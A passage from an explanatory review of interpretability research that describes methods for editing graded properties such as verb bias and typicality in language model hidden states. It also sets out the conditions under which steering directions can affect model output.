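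Larger models extended the properties less, both in Pythia (70 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and in OLMo 2 (1 to 7 billion). Sobotka and colleagues suggest that large models memorise separate facts so quickly that they gain little from grouping the creatures. The results of Rodriguez and colleagues, whose models have 2 to 9 billion parameters, may therefore not hold for much larger models.

### Editing a graded property

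Copying a state from another input can only set a property to a value that some input has. Typicality comes in degrees, so it would be useful to set it to any chosen value. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, developed a method for setting such graded properties and tried it on a grammatical one called *verb bias*.

English has two ways to describe giving: "I gave her a book" and "I gave a book to her". Verbs differ in how strongly they favour one or the other. Zhou and colleagues measured this bias for 22 verbs by the probability a model gave to the version with "to". They showed the model several sentences with the same verb and structure, and averaged its hidden states at the verb. Adding this average to the hidden state of a different verb in a new sentence made the model favour the structure of the original sentences, at least from layer 15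 of 40 in Llama 2 13B.

To edit the bias in such a vector, they

1. reduced 2,200 of the vectors to their 50 main components and put all the components on the same scale;
2. fitted a regression that predicts verb bias from the components;
3. moved each vector along the regression's direction by the smallest amount that gives the chosen prediction;
4. converted the result back into a full vector and added it to the model's hidden state.

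If z holds the components and β the regression's weights, the third step is

z′ = z + ((target − prediction) / |β|²) β

For example, let β be (1, 2) and z be (1, 0), with no constant term. The prediction is 1. To raise it to 3.5, the method adds 2.5/5 times β, or (0.5, 1). The new z is (1.5, 1), and the new prediction is 1.5 + 2 = 3.5. (For a property between 0 and 1, such as verb bias, the calculation uses a transformed scale.)

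Unedited vectors from verbs that favour "to" increased the preference for "to" more than those from other verbs. When Zhou and colleagues replaced every bias b with 1 − b, this relation reversed. When they gave all the verbs the same extreme bias, the differences between verbs almost vanished. The output followed the chosen values, which is more informative than showing that an edit in one direction has some effect.

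The method may have found a direction for producing the structure with "to", rather than a property of verbs, because the bias is itself a measure of how likely the model is to produce "to". With only 22 values of the bias, the regression could also learn to recognise individual verbs. The researchers checked this by predicting the bias of verbs left out of the fit. The rank correlation was about 0.8 from around layer 10, but weak up to layer 7. Editing already had an effect at layer 5, so the direction used there may not generalise to other verbs.

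The edits also change a vector that the researchers add to the model, rather than what the model computes when it reads a sentence normally. After a sentence with an unexpected structure for its verb, both people and models are especially likely to reuse that structure. In a second experiment, the vectors contained information about this mismatch, and editing it from layer 15 onwards changed the output as the researchers predicted. But the unedited vectors did not produce the extra tendency to reuse the structure. An edit can therefore make information affect the output when it would otherwise have had little influence.

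### The same experiment for typicality

Zhou and colleagues did not apply their method to typicality. Researchers could do so by combining it with the "daxable" question and editing the hidden state at the last token of the second noun. They would fit the regression to human typicality ratings for several categories, then test it on a category left out of the fit, such as birds.

They would then make three edits and measure the log odds of yes against no:

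| Edit | Expected result if the model uses typicality |
|---|---|
| Give the penguin the robin's value | Yes becomes about as likely as for the robin |
| Reverse the values of all the birds | Yes becomes likelier for penguins than for robins |
| Give all the birds the same value | The differences between birds shrink or disappear |

We can use the garden tools to estimate how large an effect to look for. The probabilities of 0.99 for shovels and 0.76 for hoses correspond to log odds of about 4.6 and 1.2. If the difference came entirely from typicality, giving hoses the typicality value for shovels should raise their log odds by about 3.4.

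A direction that just made the model answer yes would pass the first test, so the researchers would need other questions too. The model should still answer no when the premise and the conclusion mention different properties, and still answer that a penguin is a bird. They should also check whether it now answers that penguins fly, since an edit could affect attributes that typical birds share, as steering towards "beautiful" affected "soft". If the effect on "daxable" vanished once flight and similar attributes were held constant, the model would be using the attributes themselves, and typicality would only be a summary of them.

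Repeating the edit with random directions of the same length, and with directions fitted to word frequency, would show how much any edit of that size changes the answer. Replacing the penguin's whole hidden state with the robin's would provide the comparison that Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend.

### When an edit can affect the output

If the edit had no effect, this wouldn't prove that the model ignores typicality. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) explain when a direction can influence the output at all. For a small change v to the hidden state, the change in a concept's probability is approximately

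σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

Here Jv is the list of changes that v causes in the model's scores for all possible next tokens, and r is 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for the rest. The standard deviations σ and the correlation give each token a weight equal to its current probability. The three factors are

- *capacity*, which is how much the change affects the scores in general;
- *responsiveness*, which is highest when the concept's tokens are neither very unlikely nor almost certain;
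- *alignment*, which is whether the change favours the concept's tokens over others.

When a model is already sure of its answer, the probability of that answer changes little, which can hide an effect, as Kozlowski and Boutyline found in Qwen3 1.7B. An experiment on typicality should therefore measure changes in log odds, and should probably use a question on which the model is less sure.

Shafran and Geva tested the three factors with 50 concepts in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, comparing cases in the top and bottom quarters of each factor. Low capacity reduced the effect of an intervention by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%, while low alignment could make the intervention suppress the concept. Capacity was also concentrated in few directions, with the output sensitive to the equivalent of about 23 to 47, or roughly 1% of the hidden state's dimensions. A typicality direction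 mostly outside these would have little effect, even if it predicted the ratings well. Low capacity might also be why Cacioli's digit-boundary direction had so little effect in later layers.

The best direction for a concept also depends on the context. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in two contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. A typicality direction fitted to "This is a robin" could therefore fail on the "daxable" question even if the model uses typicality there. Researchers should fit the direction to hidden states from the question itself.

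Shafran and Geva also trained probes that could use only high-capacity directions. These *causal probes* improved steering by a median of 17% to 118%, depending on the model. Their median accuracy at detecting concepts was slightly lower (90.4% instead of 93.8%). Steering with a typicality direction found in this way would be more likely to change the model's answer.

But choosing directions for their effect on the output can again select dormant ones. In the two-entry example, the second entry has all the capacity to change the output, although it is the same for every question. Before editing, researchers would have to check that the model's representations of robins and penguins differ along the chosen direction when it reads the question normally, and that removing this difference brings its answers about the two birds closer together.
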